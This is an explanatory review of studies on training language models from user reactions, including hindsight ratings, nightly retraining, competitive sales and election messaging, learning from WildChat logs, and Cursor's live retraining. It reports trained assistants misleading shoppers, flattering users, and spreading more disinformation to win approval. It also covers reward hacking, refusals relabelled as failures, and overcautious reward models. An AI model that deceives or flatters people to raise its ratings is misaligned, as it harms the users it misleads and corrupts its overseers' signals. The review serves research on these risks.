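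In these two settings, a developer could use the same filter to check answers before users see them, which would stop most of the harm even though the model had learned to produce it. That wouldn't work for booking or risky advice, where the filter often failed to recognise the problem.

### Asking for a rating after the outcome

Filters leave the reward itself unchanged. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changed it by having raters give it after they had seen the outcome. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction.

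Let s be the true situation, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer wants. Let z be what the customer believes and intends after the conversation, and let U(s, z) be the expected benefit of what the customer then does. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are based on

value in foresight = Σ b(s | z) · U(s, z)

value in hindsight = Σ P(s) · U(s, z)

Here b is the probability that the customer assigns to each situation, and P is the probability that a separate model of the world, which hasn't seen the conversation, assigns to it. Suppose that a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant makes the customer 90% sure that an unsuitable television is suitable, the television's value in foresight is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In hindsight, with an accurate model of the world, its value is −1. Misleading the customer changes b but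 not P.

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and could expose people to losses. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the customer's decision and its result, and the rater sees both before giving feedback.

Their theorem concerns how far ahead the rater needs to see. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between a minimum and a maximum, and that each later step counts for less by a factor γ, which is below 1. It also assumes that the rater chooses between two outcomes with probability σ(βΔR), where ΔR is the difference in their total reward and β is how consistently the rater picks the better one. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the probability of choosing the first outcome lies within

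σ( β [ ΔR ± γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) ] )

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error in ΔR can be as large as 9 when the rater sees no later steps, about 3.1 when the rater sees 10, and about 0.05 when the rater sees 50. With enough later steps, the rater's choices therefore become arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw everything that followed.

The theorem has no term for mistakes in the simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that these do less harm than mistakes in the customer's beliefs, because the assistant has no incentive to try to influence mistakes that its words can't change. This argument is correct but incomplete, because the assistant still influences what the customer buys and so could learn to recommend products that the simulation wrongly treats as good.

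Liang and colleagues tested the method on assistants that recommended products, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the assistant could see a table with the price and eight features of three options, while the customer had to ask about them. Some features were unspecified, so the assistant could guess or lie about them. The customer's true benefit was 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that lacked the required feature. For a suitable option, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A larger Llama model played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

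In the shopping task, an assistant trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true benefit to customers was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the outcomes were simulated by the small assistant's own model, which was less accurate. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction while reducing the true benefit.

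These figures come from training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that keeps scoring new answers as the model changes. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, immediate ratings did less damage and the benefit was −0.51. Live training also keeps collecting reactions to the model's latest answers, so, like PPO, it may be better than DPO at finding whatever pleases customers at the time.

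Two hundred people also tested the shopping assistants, giving one rating before learning whether their purchase met the requirement and another afterwards. The average rating of the assistant trained on immediate ratings fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65, while that of the assistant trained with hindsight went from 3.69 to 3.71. The true benefit was −0.16 with the first assistant and 0.43 with the second, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%.

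An A/B test based on end-of-conversation ratings would have found almost no difference between these two assistants, even though one usually left customers with a purchase they regretted. This is the strongest evidence from human participants in these experiments, but it comes only from made-up shopping tasks with prewritten replies. The participants also learned the outcome immediately, which real customers often don't.

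Some standard tests detected a change here, whereas those that Williams and colleagues used mostly did not. Accuracy on a set of questions about whether answers contain made-up information fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings, but was 58% after training with hindsight. The assistants had practised only on shopping, so the effects on honesty went beyond the task. It is unclear why the two groups' test results differed, since they used different tasks, models and tests.

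### Retraining every night

A product that learns from its users would keep retraining for much longer than these experiments ran. Kongsilp followed some models for a simulated year in the nightly experiments that produced the example of customers giving thanks for failed work. The study is a single-author preprint with 127 runs. It used Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a phone.

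Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. The first comparison was meant to vary only the judge that chose the agents' nightly training data. The agents started with a score of about 13 out of 100.

| Judge | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
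| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly, then lost most of what they had gained. Their average score was 55 after a week, or 45 when they also had the user's words. In longer runs with the user's words, the score peaked at about 52 and fell to 5 by the end of the year, while a model trained on the true outcome still scored 61. The comparison is imperfect because agents trained with any judge other than the true outcome could also retry failed attempts and learn from the retries.

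Kongsilp then gave the job of judging to a separate model that read only the user's reaction and didn't change during the run, so the agent couldn't influence its standards. This worked fairly well while the simulated users reacted plainly. When they behaved more like people and sometimes thanked the agent for trying before they gave up, an improved version of the judge counted some of these failures as successes. Three of the five runs each trained on one to three of these failures on the first night. By the next day their scores had fallen to 0–3, and they never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

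In WebShop, the agent mostly learned to complete a purchase, which it did in 19% of tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes. The products it bought didn't match the requests any better. The collapse happened because a few examples of giving up were enough to undo this simple habit. Such examples might do less damage to a larger model with more varied skills.

A third version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It classified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells after failures as approval, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. In the fifth, the model had learned from one polite farewell on the first night, and its score fell to 0. Kongsilp designed this judge after seeing the earlier failure and included a nearly identical example in its instructions, so these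 results aren't an independent test.

By day 60 the four good runs had also fallen, to between 9 and 22, even though no more than 10% of the attempts they had learned from were failures. The strict judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was the judge. Too little data may have caused the decline, but no run tested this by using the true outcome as judge with the same small amount of data.

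On τ²-bench, where the customers couldn't see the database, the strict judge helped very little. Only 47 of the 232 conversations it accepted from the larger agent were real successes, and that agent's overall success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. However, agents trained only on real successes also declined, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. About three-quarters of the successes they trained on came from airline tasks, so these agents may have improved at those tasks while losing other skills. It is therefore unclear how much of the larger agent's decline came from training on failures that customers had thanked it for.

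The correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures in the training data and the final score is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because an agent that has already collapsed can produce only failures. It also depends partly on the runs judged by the true outcome, which had no failures in their data and high scores. Without those runs, the correlation is −0.61.

The first night is a better test because all the agents were about equally good at that point. Of the 20 WebShop runs with a separate judge of reactions, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower never accepted any attempt as one to learn from.

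A model in a large product would train on far more reactions at a time, so one polite customer couldn't quickly ruin it. But having more reactions wouldn't reduce the share of bad examples.

### Sales, votes and engagement

Businesses often care more about whether people buy something than whether they like an answer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama, to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for political candidates and posts about news stories. For each item, GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people who compared two messages, and the model trained on the message that most of them preferred. In one version of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

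The results for that version are below. GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading claims about products and for disinformation in the other two settings.

| Setting | Model | Wins over the untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
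| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou describe this as a trade-off for competitive success, but the table supports a weaker claim. Qwen became more misleading in sales while winning hardly any more customers, and Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. The abstract makes the trade-off look neater by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from Llama models trained by different methods.

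The changes are also much smaller than those Williams and colleagues found. The most striking increase, 188.6% for disinformation, was from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. One likely reason is that these models trained only once on each set of messages, while Williams and colleagues' models trained over many rounds with new conversations. The audiences also had less reason to reward a specific kind of harm.

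El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the same rate as the simulated customers. Misleading claims had increased by only about 0.3 percentage points, so they can't explain most of this advantage. The model had mainly found other ways to make products appealing, so the check doesn't show whether people reward deception.

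### Would real users' ratings have the same effect?

All this training used simulated users, which can be poor substitutes for people, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. A critic could fairly say that we can learn little about training on the public from a model trained to please an invented gullible user.

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users don't represent people in general, and that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They reply that the users only have to resemble a small minority. If a model can learn to target 2% of users, the result matters as long as a few real people would reward harmful answers, which seems very likely. Some people want approval for a bad decision, some like advice that does harm only later, and some can't see what the assistant has done. A few will deliberately reward bad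 behaviour to corrupt the model.

This is a good answer to the claim that the experiment is irrelevant, but it doesn't show how large the problem would be in a real product. That depends on the minority's share of the ratings, which could be higher or lower than its share of the users. If a product collects 10,000 ratings, a group that supplies 2% of them contributes 200. That may be enough for a model to learn from, but only if something in the conversations clearly distinguishes this group from everyone else.

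Real users can also change their minds. In therapy talk, the simulated user rated a single reply and never came back. A real person who followed the advice and lost a month's wages might complain the next day, which would give live training a correction that the experiment left out. Or the person might become more dependent on the chatbot and rate it even more highly. The experiment didn't measure which is more common, and a developer would need to follow the same users over time to find out.

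The studies with people show that assistants trained on simulated approval can also win the approval of real people, including people they serve badly. But none of these models was trained on real people's ratings. Other researchers have found that training on the choices of paid raters can make a model better at misleading them. That makes the simulated results more believable, but not the rates of harm measured in simulation.

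The models learned to lie and flatter in closed environments because the reward there was approval, so these experiments do not favour closed training over live training in general. Simulation did make it possible to supply a better reward. WebShop could score each purchase immediately, and Liang and colleagues could show a rater the simulated result before asking for an opinion. A company that trains on live reactions would have to wait for a customer's television to arrive, then rely on the customer to report any problem with it.

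## Studies that learn from recorded conversations and events

The simulated users in those experiments reacted as researchers had designed them to, whereas records of past use contain the reactions of real users. A programmer whose assistant has just edited the wrong file might write, "no, I meant the other file." The programmer writes this to get the work finished, not to train a model, but it also shows that the edit was wrong and roughly what the assistant should have done.

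To use such messages, a developer cuts each stored conversation into triples (x, y, o), where x is the conversation up to and including the request, y is the assistant's answer, and o is the user's next message. The developer has to decide what o shows about y, which is often unclear. If the request named the file, the assistant made a mistake. If it didn't, the assistant guessed, and the better lesson might be to ask which file the user means.

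### What to read from a reply

Early work ignored most of what users wrote. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. For each message, they recorded a simple fact about what the user did next, such as whether the user replied at all or wrote at least 20 words. They trained a classifier to predict this from the conversation so far. Without any change to its own weights, the chatbot then wrote 20 possible replies each time and used the one the classifier scored highest.

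Paid workers compared these replies with the chatbot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 labelled how the replies behaved. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Signal used to choose the reply | Lead over ordinary replies | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
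| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User was not negative and wrote at least 5 words | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| User was joyful and wrote at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking made the chatbot more controversial but no more popular, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking users into answering. The 20-word signal produced the best-liked replies but also more unfriendly ones, so a developer who measured only popularity would have chosen it without noticing the unfriendliness. The joy signal halved the share of controversial replies, though Pang and colleagues warn that it may also discourage serious conversations, such as those about injustice.

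Language models can now interpret replies, but the results depend on how feedback is defined. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *WILDREWARD* that, of 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat, 17% were negative about the previous answer, 1% were positive and 82% were neutral. Jin and colleagues count any clarification of the request as feedback, and their figures for WildChat imply that about 36% of follow-ups were retries with feedback.

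The model that interprets users' replies can also misread them. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. Larger models seem to do better, but a developer who trains on replies always depends on some model's interpretation of them.

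### Rewriting the faulted answer

A model can use a user's complaint to write the answer the user should have received. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, which it found in 12.8% of them. When a user was dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and used the summary to answer the earlier request again. The researchers paired each new answer with the one the user had faulted and marked the new one as preferred, which produced 20,281 pairs for training.

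Shi and colleagues trained three small models on the pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model, Microsoft's Phi 3 improved from 24.3% to 34.9%. But it also reached 32.5% when they trained it on UltraFeedback, an ordinary collection of prompts for which GPT-4 wrote and ranked the answers, so most of the gain did not require users' complaints. The difference was clearer on held-out WildChat tasks, where GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback in 45.5% of cases and the one trained on UltraFeedback in 38.8%. People who checked a sample of GPT-4's judgments agreed with 57% of them and with each other 63% of the time.

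Jin and colleagues' reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) lets the model under training write its own corrections. The method has five steps.

1. GPT-4o sorts the user's messages and picks out the retries with feedback.
2. The model rewrites its earlier answer using the user's reply.
3. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a short profile, such as a preference for statistics or a formal tone.
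4. A reward model discards any rewrite that it scores below the original, and a further filter removes low-quality examples.
5. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely, given the conversation and the profile.

The last step uses DPO, which maximises

log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ is the original answer, π is the current model, π₀ is the model before training, and β controls how strongly the pair counts. At the start both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the rewrite's probability and halves the original's, σ rises to 0.8 when β is 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers, so neither needs its own score.

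Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on another company's output. As a result, the users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, but the model learned to avoid Llama's replacements for them. A request for more detail may apply to both answers, but a complaint about a particular error may apply only to ChatGPT's.

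For the main test, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer a model's answer or the one ChatGPT had originally given. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after. A control model that learned from rewrites made without the users' feedback won 46.3%. The rest of the procedure therefore produced about 70% of the improvement, and the users' feedback added the remaining 5.7 percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2, which doesn't involve a particular user, the trained model beat the control by only half a point.

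The filter mattered even more. Training on the rewrites improved the result by 23.4 points with the filter, but only 2.5 without it. The filter's reward model was trained on ordinary preference data, so RLHI relies on conventional human feedback to filter user complaints.

Ten people each judged 50 answers and preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. However, they were judging on behalf of the WildChat users, whose own opinion of the new answers is unknown. Jin and colleagues also reported better reasoning after training on feedback about mathematics, but that feedback came from simulated users who, unlike real ones, had expert records of where each solution went wrong.

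### A reward model trained on satisfaction

Rewriting works only where a user complained. Peng and colleagues instead trained a reward model that can score any answer, including answers to new questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted users' replies in WildChat into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral or unclear, positive engagement, and explicit satisfaction. It classified uncertain cases as neutral.

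Peng and colleagues then looked for hidden approval among the neutral replies. They counted a neutral reply as positive if the user had praised a nearby answer on much the same topic, which added about 12,310 examples. They discarded the remaining neutral replies and kept about 186,000 examples with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

The reward model estimates three probabilities for each answer, namely that its level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

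R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. The score is the expected level, so it has the same meaning for every question, unlike the score of a reward model trained on pairs. On 948 held-out examples, the new model was better than conventional ones at telling well-received answers from badly received ones across different questions. But the same procedure labelled both the training and test examples, so the test would not reveal mistakes in that procedure.

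Results on standard tests of reward models were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter version had the highest score, 69.7%, on a test of choosing correct answers despite misleading differences in style. The best conventional model scored 62.8%. On a test based on human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 62.5%, slightly below the best conventional score of 64.6%.

Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For each of 20,000 prompts, the current version of Llama wrote eight answers, and training favoured the highest-scoring one over the lowest. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, while training with a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. When Llama instead learned from answers written before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. Training therefore seems to work better with answers from the current model,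 even when the reward model is based on old user reactions. All these results come from automatic benchmarks, some scored by language models, so they don't show whether people liked the trained model better.

### Comparing probabilities before and after the reply

A language model can often correct its answer after seeing the user's complaint. The self-distillation method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses this ability to find which parts of the original answer were at fault, without needing a rewritten answer or a reward model.

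The model reads the old answer twice, once after the request alone and once with the user's next message also in view. At each token, training compares the two probabilities that the model gives to what the answer actually contained. The comparison is

A = log [ π(token | request, reply) / π(token | request) ]

where both probabilities also take into account the earlier part of the answer. Suppose that the assistant had answered, "I've updated settings," meaning a file called settings. After the request alone, the model gives the word "settings" a probability of 0.6. When it can also see "no, I meant the other file," the probability falls to 0.2. Then

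A = log(0.2/0.6) = −log 3 ≈ −1.10

This number, A, replaces the reward in the policy gradient, the formula for reinforcement learning, but applies to one token instead of the whole answer. Because A is negative here, the update makes "settings" less likely after that request. If only one other word were possible there, a step of size 0.1 would reduce the probability of "settings" from 0.60 to about 0.58. A token that was more likely with the reply than without it would have a positive A. The words "I've updated" might be equally likely either way, so their A would be 0 and the update would leave them unchanged. The closer a token's probabilities with and without the reply, the smaller the update.

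The study trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 triples drawn from about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every main benchmark. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. Gains for the two Olmo models were mostly small.

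Simply imitating the stored answers worked much worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of these answers came from older and weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Self-distillation can learn from such an answer by lowering the probability of the parts the user objected to. It was also fairly robust to irrelevant replies. When a user asked for an email and then posed an arithmetic problem, the problem barely changed the probabilities of the words in the email.

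All these results come from benchmarks. The study also found that a model could adapt to one user's taste within a few hundred exchanges and reverse its behavior when that taste changed, but the users in that test were simulated.

Self-distillation has no independent standard of a good answer. The study shows that, under idealised assumptions, the method reinforces whatever the user implicitly rewards, which could include flattery. If a user wrongly insists that a correct figure is false, a model that gives in too easily will assign that figure a lower probability and learn to avoid it. The study also warns that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

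### Where the feedback hurt

Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints can make a model worse. They took 20,000 conversations from each of two collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users mostly came to compare chatbots. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the requests again, either from scratch or after seeing the user's complaint, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also trained the models with KTO on the original answers and the users' positive or negative reactions.

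GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer tasks from WildBench, where scores can be negative. These results use WildChat data.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers with positive or negative reactions (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
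| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers where users had complained, complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on the short questions. On the longer tasks, showing the complaint was worse than ignoring it and left Vicuna below its starting point. Randomly chosen requests also worked slightly better on these tasks than requests that had drawn complaints. LMSYS data produced the same pattern on the longer tasks.

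Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Their comparison of the new answers supports this. A reward model given only the original request rated the answer written with the complaint in view higher than the one written from scratch in just 19% of LMSYS cases. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, still no better than a tie. A user who adds "make it funny" has changed the request, and a model that learns to answer the original request with a joke will give later users something they didn't ask for.

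These results don't necessarily contradict those of Jin and colleagues, who removed poor rewrites, trained on the contrast between two answers, and tested whether the model suited a particular user. When they didn't remove poor rewrites, their gain nearly disappeared too. Users' words seem much more useful for learning what an individual wants than for improving answers in general. Like most of this work, the study by Liu and colleagues used a language model for its final evaluation, so it doesn't show which model people would have preferred.

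### Complaints about correct refusals

A clear complaint can also be a misleading training signal. If someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email and the assistant refuses, they may well object. A program that sorts replies by user satisfaction will then label the refusal a bad answer, and training on that label teaches the model to comply.

Refusals are rare in these collections. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of WildChat answers and about 2.5% of LMSYS answers. When there are so few examples, a few wrong labels can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b recheck the negative labels to decide whether the assistant had been right to refuse. The model corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the final data.

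With these corrections, the 4-billion-parameter reward model scored a refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0% because it more often scored an unnecessary refusal above a helpful answer. An assistant trained with this reward might become irritatingly cautious.

The check also covers only complaints. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praise an assistant for answering a request it should have refused, and that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than others. A harmful answer followed by "perfect, thanks" would pass the refusal check and keep the highest satisfaction label. Shi and colleagues reduce this risk by instructing the model that writes the preferred answers to keep them safe, but acknowledge that this is not foolproof.

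*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general filter that splits a user's reply into separate points before deciding what to learn from each. A point is a "Fix" if every answer that fully satisfies the original request also satisfies the point, such as correcting a factual error. If only some of those answers do, it is a "Spec", an optional refinement such as using a kitchen analogy. Points that are unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the request are "Null", and the model learns nothing from them. "I meant the other file" is therefore a Fix if the request identified the file and a Spec if it didn't.

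The model learns fixes through self-distillation, which changes its default answers. Specs train a separate component that reads the finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a change, so one user's taste doesn't become everyone's default. Without examples that teach this component when to leave an answer alone, the model's score on IFEval fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

This filter has no special rule for refusals. A protest against a correct refusal should count as Null, but the definition doesn't guarantee that. If the model interprets a harmful request literally, only a harmful answer fully satisfies the request, so the protest counts as a Fix. The label depends on whether the model applies its own judgment about safety when it interprets the request.

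Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Peng and colleagues' dataset. It improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but its win rate over the answers in the log rose by only 1.1 points. Li and colleagues measured that win rate with Peng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on data from the same collection of users. The study reports no comparable human judgments.

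To compare real and simulated feedback, the study used another language model to check whether each piece was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users, and matching the types of task hardly narrowed the gap. A method that works well with simulated feedback may therefore have much less to learn from with real users.

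### Events that the model cannot influence

Developers can use a logged reply to judge only the answer it responded to, but they can use a record of an outside event to score any number of new forecasts. For example, they can check any model's forecast of rain in Lisbon on a certain day against the same record, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

This makes settled forecasting questions an attractive source of reward. The developer gives the model a question and only the information that was available before the outcome. The model answers with a probability p, and the developer looks up what happened, writing o = 1 if the event occurred and o = 0 if it didn't. A suitable reward is the negative of the Brier score,

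R = −(p − o)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, predicting 70% gives an average reward of −0.21, compared with −0.25 for predicting 50% and −0.30 for predicting 100%. In general, if the true chance is q and the model predicts p, the average reward is −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting its honest estimate.

The reward is based on real outcomes, but it is noisy because a good forecast can score badly when something unlikely happens. If the true chance is always 70%, a model that forecasts 70% scores only 0.01 better per question, on average, than one that forecasts 60%. A developer would need about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Many questions also depend on the same event, so a hundred questions about one election may provide only as much information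 as a few independent ones.

Learning from real events is also slow. A question about next year's inflation can't supply a reward until next year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Using old questions avoids the wait but risks leakage, because the answer may be in the model's training text. If that text ends six months ago, only questions settled in the past six months are safe. The developer can then train the model to predict at most six months past the end of that text, which rules out training on long-range forecasts. Search results can also leak the outcome, for example through a web page updated after the outcome was known.

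Once a model is in use, its forecasts can also affect these outcomes. A forecast that a bank will fail may prompt customers to withdraw their money. The model can't use this influence to raise its training score if the training questions are already settled. If a developer rewarded a widely used model for predicting future events, the model could sometimes raise its score by helping its predictions come true.

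### What a fixed record leaves out

Conversation logs don't show how people would react to a model trained on them. Suppose 2% of the answers in a log are flattering, and users thank the assistant for 10% of these but only 5% of the others. A reward model trained on these thanks will learn to score flattery higher, and the new assistant may then flatter people in most of its answers. The log doesn't show whether users would get tired of this and stop saying thank you, or come to expect it and complain about plain answers.

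Every signal that Pang and colleagues tried made BlenderBot ask for information more often, in one case in 60% of its replies. A fixed classifier will keep favouring questions even after users tire of them. Pang and colleagues suggest releasing the improved chatbot and collecting new feedback, which could correct the excess, but they didn't test this.

Training on new reactions could also make a model more harmful. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval became more harmful over successive rounds, so a log from the first round would have contained few of the worst answers. A developer who trained on that log once and found no serious harm would have learned little about the later rounds.

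Jin and colleagues believe that a model that kept learning from its own users would improve far more than theirs did from a fixed log. Li and colleagues took a step in this direction. They trained a model, collected feedback on its new answers and trained it again, and it improved both times. But a simulator supplied the feedback, so the test shows that the procedure can be repeated but not how people would change in response.

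Simulators fine-tuned on recorded conversations can also only extrapolate from how people treated earlier assistants. WildChat's users are unusual because they received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. Shi and colleagues report that people are about twice as likely to write feedback when they are dissatisfied, so a model trained on these comments learns mostly from unhappy users. Developers can collect new records after each release, but the more often they do, the closer this comes to live training.

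## Products that retrain on their users' behaviour

Cursor retrains its Composer model on the reactions of the programmers who use it, and has cut the time between collecting those reactions and releasing the retrained model to a few hours. Jackson and colleagues described this method, which they call real-time RL, in March 2026. Meta has tested a slower version on its chatbot, and Tencent has trained a code-completion model on the code its users ended up writing. These companies can observe how real people respond to a retrained model, which was not possible in the studies of recorded conversations. Most of what they have published concerns reactions that came soon after the model's answer.

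### Cursor's five-hour loop

The cycle starts with a version of Composer answering real requests. Software in the editor records how programmers react, and Cursor's data systems turn the reactions into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. The training system then adjusts the model's weights, and Cursor runs the new version through test suites that include CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes about five hours.

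Cursor hasn't published the full reward. Jackson and colleagues say part of it comes from the edits the model makes. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular response, but declined to discuss the reward used in simulation.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Suppose one version of an assistant asks a question before 40% of its edits, users find this irritating, and an update cuts the share to 20%. Training on the same reactions again would reduce the share further, even if users welcomed most of the remaining questions. Only reactions to the new version can show when to stop. Jackson and colleagues give this as one reason to avoid old data, which they say makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

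A developer can correct for old data by giving more weight to sessions that the new version would be more likely to produce. But in long sessions the weights become extreme. If the new version is 5% more likely to take each of 50 actions, that session counts about 11 times as much as before (1.05⁵⁰). A few such sessions can dominate an already noisy update.

Cursor first used live training for Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If Tab had as many opportunities to make suggestions as before, programmers accepted about the same number in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

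### A small effect and the data it needs

Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test for Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code base rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait for the model, fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and the company gives no confidence intervals, sample sizes or test length. It also doesn't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

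That matters for how much data the test needed. A common rule of thumb for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect is

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of cases in each group, p is the rate before the change, and d is the difference to detect. Suppose that programmers kept half of the edits at baseline. A relative increase of 2.28% would raise this to 51.14%, and detecting it would take about 31,000 cases per group. An increase of 2.28 percentage points, to 52.28%, would take only about 7,700. The fall in complaints could need more, because complaints are probably rarer. If 10% of follow-ups were dissatisfied and the fall was relative, the rule gives about 147,000.

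These numbers are right only if every case is independent, but one programmer supplies many edits, and some programmers keep nearly everything. If each person contributes m cases whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many cases. With 50 edits per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, and the 31,000 cases become about 180,000. Cursor can probably collect that many quickly, but a company with a few hundred users would struggle to tell whether an update of this size had helped.

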